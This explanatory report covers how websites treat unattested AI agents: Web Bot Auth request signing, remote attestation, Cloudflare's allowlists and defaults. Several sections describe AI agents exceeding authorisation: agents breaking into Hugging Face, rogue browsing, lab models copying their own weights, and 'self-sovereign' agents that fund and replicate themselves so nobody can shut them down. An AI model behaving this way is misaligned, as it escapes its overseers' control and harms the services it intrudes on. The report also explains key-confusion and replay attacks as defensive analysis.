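# Unattested AI Agents: Allowlists or an Open Web

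## What an unattested agent is and why a service has to decide about it

An AI agent is software driven by an AI model that takes actions online towards a goal, such as opening web pages, logging in to accounts, filling a basket and paying. Some agents carry proof of where they come from. For example, the company that runs an agent may attach a cryptographic signature to each request, which a website can check against a key the company has published. Such proof is an *attestation*, a checkable statement by a known party about an agent. An *unattested agent* presents no attestation that the website accepts, either because it has none or because the website has no reason to trust whoever issued it.

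Services, meaning the websites, platforms and programming interfaces that receive these requests, have to decide how to respond to an unattested agent. One policy is *default deny*, under which a service keeps an *allowlist* of admitted senders and refuses everyone else or makes them pass a test first. The web developed under the opposite policy, which is to answer anyone and block those who cause trouble. People who work on AI agents and on web infrastructure now disagree about how much of that open policy to keep.

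### Four callers at one shop

Take an online shop that sells cameras. Within the same minute, four agents ask it for the same product page.

One agent belongs to a large technology company, which signs its agents' requests. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare, which filters traffic between websites and their visitors, as companies that already do this. Another agent belongs to a hobbyist, who runs it at home on an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that make up the trained network) anyone can download and use without the developer's involvement. She wrote the rest of the software over a weekend and has never published a key. The third is a mass-market consumer product whose maker does not sign its requests. The last is a model running on rented computers with no human in charge, and nobody asked it to look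 at cameras or would notice if it stopped.

An agent can have a developer, an operator and a principal. The *developer* built the model or the agent software. The *operator* runs the agent and sends its traffic. The *principal* is the person or firm the agent acts for, and whom others can hold responsible. The large company is both the developer and the operator of its agent, and the customer who wants a camera is the principal. The hobbyist is both operator and principal, and shares the developer's role with the laboratory that trained the model. The ownerless model also has a developer, but it is troubling to deal with because it has no principal.

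Attestations also differ in what they establish, which may be who sent the request, what software is running, or who authorised the action. People often confuse these. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), reporting on a workshop about infrastructure for AI agents, propose an "agent profile" with separate entries for the agent's models, components and provider, for its principal, and for what the agent may do and who approved it. The signature on the large company's request shows the shop only that the request came from that company's machines, not which model composed it or whether the customer really agreed to spend $2,000 on a lens.

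The shop learns much less about the other three callers. Every request arrives with a network address and usually an encrypted connection. The client may add a line of text naming its browser, but that line can contain anything. The address can suggest a home line or a data centre, but this is a weak clue because hobbyists rent servers and some automated traffic travels through other people's home connections. The shop cannot tell from the request whether a responsible person stands behind it.

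Identifying an unattested agent can be hard even for specialists. Between September 28 and October 8, 2026, agents on rented cloud servers repeatedly tried to get information out of Amap, a Chinese map service owned by Alibaba. A research group called Swarmchasers recorded 2,818 attempts and described the agents as "rogue", according to The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*. The researchers traced the servers to Tencent's cloud and exchanged messages with the agents, but still could not establish which models were at work, as TechRadar's *Thanks again for your help!* recounts. Tencent then explained that the agents were its own, part of an evaluation of other companies' models, and that some of their browsing had been unintended. A shop has to decide about an agent before the page loads, without the days these researchers had to investigate.

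### Why the web has admitted strangers

Web browsers and other clients do not prove their identity when they request a page. Cloudflare calls web clients "unauthenticated by default" and credits this simplicity with part of the web's success. A server can answer a request without knowing what software sent it, so anyone could write a new browser or search engine that immediately worked with every site.

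Automated visitors got one extra rule, a file called robots.txt in which a site's owner can list pages for them to leave alone. Compliance is voluntary, but owners accepted this because search engines that copied their pages also sent them readers. When a visitor caused trouble, the owner relied on rough signals. For example, a server might block or slow down an address that sent ten times as many requests as the others, even though an office full of people might share that address.

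That bargain has been breaking down, and the evidence people cite most often is a traffic count. On June 3, 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had overtaken humans, which he had not expected until 2027. Bots accounted for 57.5% of web requests, according to Shrivastava's *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance*. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a Cloudflare report by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, later made the broader claim that over half of all Internet traffic is now non-human.

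The broad version of the claim goes further than the data. According to HWSW's *Cloudflare*, a Hungarian news report, the 57.5% covers only requests for HTML pages, on a network that carries roughly a fifth of websites. The same report cites a security specialist, Davi Ottenheimer, who reads Cloudflare's public data as showing that overall traffic is still mostly human. Cloudflare also sells tools for controlling bots, so it has a commercial interest in the headline. The share of requests also doesn't show the share of visitors, because a small number of agents can make a very large number of requests. Thubron's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* repeats Prince's example of a person who looks at five websites when shopping for a camera, while an agent looks at 5,000.

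Most of this automated traffic may not come from agents in the sense that matters to the shop. Shrivastava distinguishes agents, which carry out tasks with several steps, from crawlers, which scan sites in bulk for search indexes or model training, and fetchers, which look something up when a user asks a chatbot a question. In June 2026, 52% of crawler requests whose purpose Cloudflare can identify were for AI training, up from 22% in spring 2025.

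The published figures for agents themselves are growth rates, and they vary so widely that the upward direction is safer to rely on than any one number. Hadfield and colleagues cite Cloudflare for a rise of more than 1,700% in agent requests. The Next Web's *Dead internet theory becomes measurable fact as AI agents flood the web* gives nearly 8,000% in a year for agents that click, fill in forms and make transactions. The two rates probably measure different things, and growth that fast usually starts from a small base. Fastly, another company that delivers web traffic, reports a lower figure for all AI-related bots. Their requests on its network rose about 30% between January and May 2026, some 6.5 times faster than human traffic.

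By autumn 2026 ordinary customers were sending agents to shops. Meta's personal assistant, Muse, can fill shopping carts and book travel. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that Muse encountered checks at Walmart, one of Meta's retail partners, that required it to prove it was human. Walmart said it had never meant those checks to stop the assistant. The property site Zillow has also acknowledged that its anti-scraping defences sometimes block agents it permits. Other refusals, including Amazon's, are deliberate.

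Walmart's case shows why a service cannot really postpone the decision. A shop that has never thought about agents already has a policy on them, because whoever configured its bot filter chose one. The defaults are also changing. Since September 15, 2026, new domains on Cloudflare have by default admitted search crawlers but blocked training bots and agents on pages that carry advertising. Owners can change this setting, but many never change defaults.

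### Escaped, rogue and self-sustaining

The ownerless model causes the most alarm of the four callers, and the usual explanation of its origin is self-exfiltration. A *self-exfiltrated model* has copied its own parameters out of its developer's control and runs somewhere else. No such case is publicly known. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, October 9, 2026) sorted that year's incidents and found that AI systems had already broken into other people's computers and broken out of the environments meant to contain them, but that full escape remained hypothetical.

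In tests reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) got models to copy their weights onto other machines. *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă*, a Romanian news article from Playtech, notes that this is a laboratory result and not evidence that models are spreading uncontrolled on the internet.

The lack of a known case may not be very reassuring, because one could go undetected. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reviewed the incidents known by August 2026, all of which began in tests of models' hacking ability. The unwanted behaviour took at least several days to detect each time, and in some cases months, even though someone was supposed to be monitoring those models. Nobody would have that job for a copy running on a rented server.

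"Rogue" does not mean the same thing as "escaped" or "ownerless", as Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, explains in his newsletter Hyperdimensional (2026). The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 had gone rogue, since no human knew of or approved what they were doing. But their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, which a person could have unplugged as a last resort. Ball contrasts them with "self-sovereign" agents, which pay for the computers they run on and have no single location where someone could switch them off. Some of these will also be rogue, but Ball thinks others may do useful work and obey the law.

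The term comes from Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, who define such an agent by four properties. It works without real-time human oversight, obtains and spends its own resources, can move or copy itself between hosts, and adapts when conditions change. They treat these as a ladder. An ordinary agent stops when its sponsor cuts off the money or the accounts. One step up, the agent funds itself, which requires that

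E[R] ≥ C,

where E[R] is the revenue it can expect over some period and C is everything it spends in that period on running the model, tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. An agent at this stage still depends on its host, and the host can shut it down however much money it has. To get past that, it has to start new copies faster than others take them down. At the top of the ladder it can also rewrite its own strategies and code when a platform shuts it out.

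In April 2026, Qu and colleagues found only limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long. Their examples suggest that an agent could plausibly break even, but with a thin margin. They mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week and, separately, a model that costs around a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or about $168 for a full week. These were different systems, and nobody showed that the second could have earned the $200. Still, costs have been falling and models have improved since.

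An ownerless agent that contacts the shop may have been launched on purpose rather than have escaped. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) cites an experiment called Spore.fun, whose agents hold their own cryptocurrency wallets and social media accounts, pay for their own computing, and cannot be stopped by a human. Ball reports having met people, some of them well funded, who intend to release swarms of such agents. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, describes a halfway case in which agents from iLands have to cover their running costs and message strangers asking for $20, but run on a company's platform, so the shop could still complain to an operator.

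### The two positions

Those who favour refusing unattested agents argue that a shop cannot tell a hobbyist's agent from a model with no owner, and that if the agent does damage there may be nobody to bill or sue. Hadfield and colleagues argue for agent IDs because people harmed by an untraceable agent have no recourse, although they would match the requirement to the stakes rather than refuse every agent without an ID. A blocklist is poor protection because a banned sender can return a minute later under a new name, whereas an allowlist puts the burden on the newcomer. Refusal would also hit self-sustaining agents hardest, because they have to cover their costs from what they earn. Each marketplace, cloud provider or payment service that turns them away lowers their revenue or raises their costs, and enough refusals could push them below break-even. An honest sender only has to show who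 they are, as people already do when they open a bank account. If no model has escaped yet, the checks can be in place before any does.

Defenders of the open web are most concerned about the hobbyist, who has done nothing wrong but is shut out by default deny because no recognised party vouches for her. Cloudflare, though it helps large companies sign their requests, proposes testing any new method of control by asking whether anyone, anywhere in the world, can still build their own device or browser, run any operating system and get access to the web. Defenders argue that once most services rely on the same few allowlists, the answer is no, and whoever keeps the lists decides who may write software for the web. A new search engine would then need its competitors' permission. They also object to asking for a name, because a shop needs to know whether a client behaves in a way the shop can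 support, and known senders can behave badly. Refusal, they add, hurts real people, while the escaped model is so far hypothetical. Ball, who does want agents to carry persistent identifiers, warns that a self-sustaining agent that cannot get lawful work to cover its costs has every reason to turn to crime.

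## How an agent signs its requests and what the signature proves

Web Bot Auth is the main protocol for signing an agent's requests. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has since taken it up. The protocol builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general method for signing web requests that the IETF published in 2024 as RFC 9421.

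Services could already go by the name a bot gave or check its network address against a list, but both are weak clues to who sent a request. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the protocol's current draft, explains why address lists work badly. Cloud platforms own most of the addresses and rent them out, so little connects a published list to the firm sending the traffic. An operator that buys its own addresses pays a lot for them and may inherit a previous owner's bad reputation. An operator could instead agree on a secret password with individual websites, but it can't do so with every website its agent might visit, whereas a signature needs no prior arrangement.

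### From a key pair to a checked request

The operator first generates two matching keys. The private key stays on the operator's machines, and the public key can go to anyone. For a message m and a private key sk, the operator's software computes a signature

σ = Sign(sk, m).

Anyone with the public key pk can then compute Verify(pk, m, σ), which returns true only if someone signed exactly the message m with the matching private key. Nobody has published a practical way to produce a valid signature σ from the public key alone.

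Next, the operator publishes the public key in a *key directory*, a small file on its own domain. The file is always at `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`, so a service knows where to look. It lists each key's value and identifier, and often the dates between which the key is valid. The identifier is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the key, so the operator cannot choose it.

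Now suppose the large company's agent asks the camera shop for a product page at noon UTC on December 5, 2026. In the draft's format, the request would look like this, with the long values shortened and one line broken up for reading:

```
GET /cameras/x200 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agents.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
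    created=1796472000;expires=1796472060;
    keyid="poqk...8r0U";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:gHzp...h33g==:
```

The first two lines are what any browser sends: the page it wants and the site it wants it from.

`Signature-Agent` names the domain that holds the key directory. A request can carry more than one signature, so the label `sig1` links this line to the two below it.

`Signature-Input` lists in parentheses the parts of the request that the signature covers: in this case, the method (GET), the shop's domain, the path of the page and the `Signature-Agent` line. The signature's start and end times come next, in seconds since the start of 1970, and are 60 seconds apart. The `keyid` identifies one key from the directory, and the `tag` marks the signature as belonging to Web Bot Auth.

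`Signature` is σ itself. To compute it, the agent's software first writes out the covered parts in a fixed form, and this text is the message m:

```
"@method": GET
"@authority": shop.example
"@path": /cameras/x200
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://agents.example"
"@signature-params": (the contents of Signature-Input)
```

The last line matters because without it someone could change the expiry time and keep using the signature.

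When the request arrives, the shop fetches the directory from the named domain, or uses a saved copy, and finds the key with the right identifier. It rebuilds m from the request, runs Verify, and compares the expiry time with its own clock. The check fails if the rebuilt m differs from the signed one by even one character. Engineers at the ticket seller SeatGeek, who wrote their own checker for ChatGPT agent's requests, warn against leaving the query string in the path, adding a second pair of quotation marks around the domain, and assuming that the covered parts always come in the same order. Most shops would leave all this to a company such as Cloudflare that already filters their traffic.

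The check can also be inconclusive, for example when the directory is offline. Meunier and Major recommend that services distinguish this from a failed signature. Otherwise an operator's outage would make all its genuine requests look forged.

The software developer Simon Willison found these headers on a real request from ChatGPT agent in August 2025. Its signature covered the same four parts and was valid for an hour. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* includes a copy of OpenAI's directory, which lists the same key identifier.

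A service that checks signatures carelessly can still misidentify the sender. Suppose an attacker publishes a key on his own domain and sends the shop a few requests that correctly name that domain, so the shop saves the key. He then signs a request with the same key but names OpenAI's domain in `Signature-Agent`. If the shop looks up saved keys by identifier alone, it will find the attacker's key, verify the signature, and attribute the request to OpenAI without checking OpenAI's directory. The draft therefore requires services to store each key with the address it came from.

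Jonathan Hoyland raised a related worry at the working group's November 2025 meeting, that anyone can put someone else's public key in their own directory, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). The draft's optional solution is for the directory to include a signature made with each key it lists. Someone who had only copied a public key could not produce that signature for their own domain.

### An unfinished standard that companies already use

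The IETF approved a working group for the protocol on October 23, 2025. The group's charter page, the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, lists April 2026 as the target for sending the main specification to the IETF's steering group for approval, but the group did not adopt a draft until September 1, 2026. In *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, Rijo (2026) counts about ten months in which the group had no document of its own while companies ran the protocol on live traffic. Details of the protocol changed during that time, and the request Willison found gives the domain in an older format that some deployments still send.

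Some of the delay may reflect doubts about the design. At the November 2025 meeting, Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell asked the group to define the problem and its use cases first. Campbell also suggested a simpler alternative, in which the client presents a certificate when it opens the encrypted connection. The argument for signing the request instead is that the signature travels with it. Many websites receive their traffic through a filtering company, and the agent's encrypted connection ends there, so the website would usually never see the certificate.

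Under its charter, the group will not authenticate the person using an agent, define a vocabulary for what bots intend to do, track bots' reputations, or work on telling unsigned bots from people. The charter also excludes programming interfaces and other content not meant for humans, although agents use those too. Meunier and Major add that a service learns nothing about a sender from a missing signature, and that their draft gives services no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently, so a shop that refuses them is applying its own policy.

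Several of the companies that sign do so only in part:

- OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT agent and, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, from the cloud browser in its ChatGPT Work product.
- Google signs some requests from its Google-Agent, and Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* still describes this as an experiment. The company advises websites to keep checking network addresses as well, as Search Engine Journal reports.
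- Amazon signs browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore, a platform on which other firms run their agents.
- Meta appears to have started around October 12, 2026, without announcing it. Jérôme Segura of the bot-detection company DataDome noticed signatures on a small share of requests from the Muse assistant and from one of Meta's crawlers, as described by Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*. Segura gave no count, and "testing" is his word for it, not Meta's.

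An unsigned request that claims to come from Google or Meta may be genuine. A shop that refused every unsigned request in autumn 2026 would have turned away most of Muse's traffic along with the hobbyist's.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a private key matching a public key in a given domain's directory signed the covered parts of the request. The key is tied to the domain because normally only the people who control a domain can publish a file at the directory's path.

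The signature prevents anyone without the key from passing as the domain's owner, and it lets the shop recognise the same sender next month, even if the operator has moved to new network addresses or replaced its keys. After three months without trouble from agents.example, the shop has a reason to trust it that an address list could not have provided.

But the shop still has to know whose domain it is. Someone who registers a domain that looks like OpenAI's can publish a key there and produce valid signatures. He can also abandon that domain after misbehaving and register another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want services to recognise them.

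A signature doesn't prove good intent, although some of the marketing suggests it does. Browserbase, which rents out browsers for agents to use, announced that Web Bot Auth would let it assert its customers' "good intentions" in a cryptographically secure way. Browserbase can screen its customers and promise that they are well-behaved, but the cryptography shows only that the promise comes from Browserbase.

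A signature doesn't identify the model either, because the operator's software adds it after the model has decided what to request. The operator could switch to a different model and the shop would see no change. Nor does a signature prove that a model is involved. The draft's examples of an "agent" are Chromium, a browser, and curl, a simple tool for fetching web pages, so a ten-line script can sign its requests, and so can a hosted browser that a person is operating by hand.

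The shop also cannot learn from the signature who the user is. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* marks the agent as "intermediary", which means that end users can control it. Their requests all carry the same domain, so the shop cannot use the signature to tell them apart.

### Hardware that vouches for the software

A stronger kind of attestation covers the program itself. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter, and can then report what is running there. Engineers call this *remote attestation*. It would work roughly like this for the large company's agent:

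1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and publishes a certificate for it.
2. When the agent software loads, the chip computes a hash h of the code.
3. The software generates its own key pair inside the protected area, with public key pk.
4. The shop sends a random number r, and the chip signs h, pk and r together. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
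5. The shop checks the chip's signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and checks that h belongs to a program it accepts. From then on, it knows that a request signed with the key matching pk came from that program.

If the hash includes the model's parameters, the shop also learns which model the program loaded. For an open-weight model, anyone can compute the expected hash from the published files. Phones already use a simpler version of this, in which Apple or Google vouches that an app is an unmodified copy running on a genuine device.

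This closes some of the gaps that Web Bot Auth leaves, but the shop has to do more work. It needs a list of acceptable hashes, and the hash changes with every software update. Someone also has to examine the code, since a hash of harmful software is just as easy to verify. If the hobbyist fine-tunes her model on a few hundred examples, its hash no longer matches the published one, even if the change is harmless.

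A more basic problem is that an agent's behaviour depends heavily on instructions that arrive after the code has loaded. The same approved program and model can compare camera prices or try stolen card numbers. A different model on another computer could also control the program, and the chip's report would look the same. An attested program rules this out only if its code restricts what it accepts from outside, and a general-purpose assistant can't restrict that much.

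The hardware is not perfectly secure either. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from commercial chips, sometimes by attaching equipment to the machine's memory, and an operator who wants to cheat has physical access to the machine. Consumer graphics cards, on which many hobbyists run their models, generally don't support attestation. Web Bot Auth lets an agent sign extra headers, so an operator could send a hardware report that way, but the draft defines no format for one.

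### Why nobody vouches for each copy of a downloaded model

When OpenAI runs ChatGPT agent in its own cloud, it is both developer and operator, so its servers can sign each request the agent sends. The developer of an open-weight model can't sign requests this way because they don't pass through its servers. Thousands of people copy the published parameters to machines the developer doesn't know about.

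The developer could not solve this by putting a signing key in the download, because everyone who downloaded the model would have the same private key. A signature would prove only that the sender had a copy of a public file.

A self-exfiltrated model would lack its developer's signature for much the same reason. The signing key sits on the operator's servers and is no part of the model's parameters, so a model that copied only its parameters would leave the key behind. (It might steal the key too, but that is a different failure.)

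The hobbyist can still sign as an operator. She generates a key pair, puts the public key on a domain she owns, and adds a signing library to her agent. If she has no domain, the draft lets her publish the key at an ordinary URL on someone else's site, though the site's owner does not vouch for the key. Neither the model's developer nor the IETF has to approve her.

Her signature proves the same thing as the large company's, but the shop has never heard of her domain. When she returns, it can tell little more than that she is the same caller. She also gives up some privacy, because every service she visits can record the same identifier, and her domain may stand for one person, whereas millions share OpenAI's. Meunier and Major suggest keys that represent a role or a company instead of an individual, but this is little help to someone whose agent works only for her.

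The ownerless model on rented computers could sign its requests the same way the hobbyist does. It would need a domain and somewhere to host a small file, and an agent that can pay for its own servers can probably get both. A shop that admitted any request with a valid signature would therefore admit the ownerless model too. Signing helps to exclude it only if the shop also keeps an allowlist of the domains it trusts.

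### Where signing breaks down

Even a signature from a trusted domain can mislead, for example through *replay*, in which someone copies a signed request and sends it again. The draft requires the signature to cover at least the service's domain and the `Signature-Agent` line. A signature that covers only these works for any page and any action on that site until it expires, and the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. Encryption keeps strangers on the network from reading the signature, but a filtering company or anyone with access to a server log that recorded it might be able to. They could take the signature from a request to view a camera and attach it to an order for 40 cameras.

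Operators can reduce the risk by having the signature cover the method and path, as in the example above. Covering the body of the request, which usually holds an order's contents, takes an extra step because the draft does not require it. Operators can also make signatures expire sooner. According to Rijo's explainer, Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it does not check for repeated requests. To check for them, a service needs a *nonce*, a number that the agent uses only once, and a record of the nonces it has already seen. That record is hard for a large service to keep because each of its many servers must check the same list before answering.

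Shared keys on hosting platforms are a more common problem, since they come from ordinary use rather than an attack. Amazon signs AgentCore's browser traffic with the service's own key, although it plans separate keys for customers. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduced a category for agents that end users direct but the platform signs for. A shop then sees a careful price-comparison firm and a ticket scalper as one sender if both rent from the same platform. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* (2026) describes Cloudflare's example, a personal assistant called Ezra who runs errands for four clients. A bank that catches one client guessing passwords can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three.

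The draft advises against sharing a key among unrelated agents. It also allows two signatures on one request, so a customer's agent can sign first and the hosted browser can then add a signature that covers the first. The shop could then ban the customer without banning the platform. But the second signature shows only that the browser forwarded a request carrying the first one. It does not show that the customer's agent authorised the browser to act for it.

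Signing is hardest for agents that run on a user's own computer. Anyone who installed the software could get at a key stored inside it. The company could instead vouch for a separate key on each machine, but it would be vouching for computers it does not control. Such agents often send no signature. *Silent Agents Are Already on Your Site*, Maynard's post for the web security company Akamai, reports that OpenAI signs the requests of its Dots agents when they run in the cloud, but not when they use the customer's computer. OpenAI advises customers to try their own computer if a website blocks the cloud browser. A shop that blocks the signed agent may therefore receive unsigned requests from the same agent a minute later, over a customer's home connection.

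## How allowlists are built and who runs them

A shop that wants to admit only the signers it trusts needs a list of them. Few shops have the time or the traffic records to compile one, but the company that filters their traffic may already keep one. Cloudflare, for example, gives bots and agents that pass its checks the status *Verified* and lists them in BotBase, its directory of known bots.

### From application to listing

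Suppose the hobbyist wants Cloudflare to list the agent that watches camera prices for her. She needs a Cloudflare account, because the application form is in the dashboard that the company's customers use. Laxman, in *BotBase for Operators*, explains what she has to declare, besides how the agent proves its identity:

- **What the agent does.** She can select several behaviours, such as acting for a user, indexing pages for search or training models.
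- **How it uses what it reads.** The levels run from storing nothing, through indexing and quoting with a link, to summarising and reproducing the content.
- **Who runs it.** A *direct* operator sends only its own traffic. An *intermediary* carries requests that other people initiate, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT agent.

Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, the programme's policy page, sets two requirements. The agent must identify itself honestly, through a Web Bot Auth signature, a published list of network addresses with a stable browser name, or reverse DNS (which looks up the domain name for a network address). It also must not abuse its access, which means obeying robots.txt, keeping to a reasonable request rate and having no record of attacking sites or evading their owners' wishes. A signature would suit the hobbyist best, since the address of a home connection can change.

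Until August 2026, a Cloudflare employee reviewed every application. Software now checks whether the agent duplicates an existing entry, whether its name could be confused with another bot's, and whether the claimed proof of identity works. If the hobbyist's agent passes, Cloudflare can list it right away. Otherwise, an employee receives the application with the problem marked.

None of the checks Laxman describes would reveal whether the operator named on the form exists. They also provide little evidence of conduct, because a new agent has no record. The requirement not to abuse access therefore works mostly after admission, when Cloudflare can watch what the agent does.

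Cloudflare automated the review because yearly submissions had grown about sevenfold since 2023. By November 2026 the directory had more than 800 entries and was receiving around 50 applications a week, according to Biometric Update.

The number of entries is a poor measure of how many people the directory covers, because a single entry can stand for millions of users. In August 2025, Cloudflare introduced a category called *signed agents* for agents that platforms sign for. The first were ChatGPT agent, the hosted browsers of Browserbase and Anchor Browser, and Goose, an open-source tool from the company Block. Cloudflare used two of its own products to explain how signed agents differ from verified bots. Its hosted browser did not qualify as a verified bot, because customers decide where it goes. A scanner that runs on that browser did qualify, because Cloudflare directs it and gives it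 its own signature. Under the current policy, both kinds are "Verified", and the direct and intermediary labels distinguish them.

Small operators may also have too little traffic to qualify. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* reports that applicants had to reach a minimum volume of traffic, and that Cloudflare delisted entries that became inactive and relisted them when their traffic resumed. Neither of the two current requirements mentions volume, so this rule may have lapsed. If it still applies, an agent that checks a few prices each morning would probably not meet it.

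Once Cloudflare accepts an agent, anyone can see its traffic patterns on Cloudflare Radar, the company's public statistics site, which has a page for each verified bot. Readers can't learn anything about an individual user of ChatGPT agent from its page, but the hobbyist's page would show when her own agent was active.

Cloudflare's documents conflict on whether rejected applicants can see the reason. Laxman writes that an applicant's submission history gives the reason and the steps to fix the problem, after which they can apply again. According to the policy page, the dashboard does not show the reason, and applicants should contact customer support. That page may be out of date, since Cloudflare made the August changes after operators complained that applying felt like a black box. Cloudflare has published no target for review times, as PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times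 since 2023 as review turns automatic* notes.

Cloudflare can also remove an agent later. Its examples of violations include traffic that does not match the declared purpose, an address list that also covers other traffic, and an AI crawler that ignores the delay a site asks for between requests. Some other grounds involve no bad intent, such as leaving a vulnerability unpatched or losing control of the listed addresses to an attacker. As part of a proposal called Trusted Agent Delegation, Cloudflare plans to tighten the requirements so that operators will have to show how they hold their own users accountable, but it has given no date for the change.

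### What a listing changes

A listing does not by itself get the hobbyist's agent into the shop. Cloudflare admitted Verified bots by default until July 2026. Lee and Becker explain in *Your site, your rules* that a Verified bot now gets in only if the site allows its category, while Cloudflare still blocks bots without the status by default. These rules apply only on sites that use Cloudflare's bot protection, and only to traffic that Cloudflare recognises as automated.

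Site owners on every Cloudflare plan, including the free one, can set separate rules for search crawlers, agents and AI training. They can allow agents, block them everywhere, or block them only on pages where Cloudflare's software detects advertising. According to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*, blocking a category stops its Verified members as well as unverified bots of the same kind. Allowing a category only means that this setting doesn't block it, so an unlisted agent can still fail the site's other checks.

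Cloudflare assigns each bot to a category, and the categories do not always match what a site owner cares about. In *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point*, a Search Engine Journal columnist allows crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity, whose assistants show his pages to readers, but blocks those from ByteDance and Meta because he gets nothing in return. All five companies train models, so he cannot implement this policy with a single rule for training. Customers of Cloudflare's enterprise bot product can write rules for individual bots.

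### The defaults of September 15, 2026

Cloudflare's defaults apply to site owners who never open these settings. In its press release, the company calls the September defaults "recommended settings" and says they depend on whether a site carries advertising. Settings also changed on some existing sites, as Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* describes.

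| Site | Search | AI training | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New site with advertising | Allow | Disallow | Block on pages with ads |
| New site without advertising | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Existing site that used the old "Block AI Bots" switch | Allow | Disallow | Block on pages with ads |

Cloudflare's "disallow" setting is milder than "block". It adds a line to the site's robots.txt asking crawlers not to train on the site's content and blocks crawlers that only collect training data, but it still lets in approved crawlers that serve both search and training. According to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages*, there is no setting milder than "block" for agents. The agent category includes AI-controlled browsers and the tools that fetch a page when someone asks a chatbot a question.

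Lee and Becker justify the rule by saying that an advertisement shows the owner wanted a person to see the page. The rule therefore has little to do with attestation. A new camera magazine funded by advertising will by default block ChatGPT agent from any page with an ad, despite the agent's signature. A new camera shop without advertising has no default rule against agents as a category, though its ordinary bot protection may still stop the hobbyist's unlisted agent.

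The change may have surprised some owners of existing sites. The old "Block AI Bots" switch targeted crawlers that collect training data. If an owner turned it on in 2025 to keep her articles out of training sets and never changed the setting, her site has also been refusing her readers' agents on pages with ads since the migration. It is less clear whether free accounts that had never used the switch were moved to the new defaults. In July, Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* reported that they would be unless their owners opted out, but the September press release mentions only new websites.

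The July plan was also much harsher on search companies. Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and training, and Cloudflare intended to block those crawlers on any site that blocked training. After talks with the operators, it created an "Accountable" label instead. An operator qualifies if it lets sites opt out of training and of AI summaries, shows them how it uses each page, and confirms that opting out of training will not hurt their search ranking. It can also qualify by committing to do these things by a deadline. All three companies got the label partly because of such commitments.

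This outcome seems reasonable for publishers, since fewer than 1% of site owners on Cloudflare block search crawlers and most would lose readers if Google disappeared. But it also shows how much an applicant's size matters. Companies that websites cannot do without discussed the terms of admission and got time to meet them, while a hobbyist fills in a form.

### Lists that anyone can publish

Cloudflare has also proposed a way for others to keep lists. In Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025), its engineers start from a practical problem. A website can look up the keys of a few famous agents by hand, but not those of the next thousand or the next million. Their answer is a *registry*, a plain text file of web addresses where a service can find agents' keys. Anyone may write one and put it on a public file server or send it by email. For example, a photography club could publish this:

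```
# Large shopping assistants
https://agents.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory

# Members' own projects
https://hobbyist.example/camera-bot
```

The first address leads straight to a key directory. The other leads to a *Signature Agent Card*, which works like a business card for an agent. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, a working draft from engineers at Cloudflare and Amazon, define its format. The hobbyist's card might look like this:

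```
{
  "client_id": "https://hobbyist.example/camera-bot",
  "client_name": "Camera Price Watcher",
  "contacts": ["mailto:owner@hobbyist.example"],
  "jwks_uri": "https://hobbyist.example/.well-known/
      http-message-signatures-directory",
  "web_bot_auth": {
    "trigger": "fetcher",
    "targeted-content": "Camera prices",
    "rate-expectation": "avg=1rps;max=2rps"
  }
}
```

The `client_id` is the card's own address, and a service has to reject the card if it finds it anywhere else, so nobody can pass off a copy from another domain as the original. `jwks_uri` says where the keys are. The last part declares that a user triggers the agent's visits, that it looks for camera prices, and that it expects to send one request per second on average and two at most. (The line break in the key address is only for reading.)

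A shop that uses the club's registry downloads the file, fetches each card listed in it, and saves the keys each card points to. When a signed request arrives, the shop checks whether the signature matches one of the saved keys. A shop can import several registries. Cloudflare has published a demonstration for a common web server that does this with a few lines of configuration.

However, the hobbyist writes her own card, and almost every field is optional. The format doesn't enforce her promised limit of two requests per second. The registry is just a list of addresses, with no field for why its keeper included an agent or what checks the agent passed. A shop that imports the club's file has to find out for itself how carefully the club vets agents.

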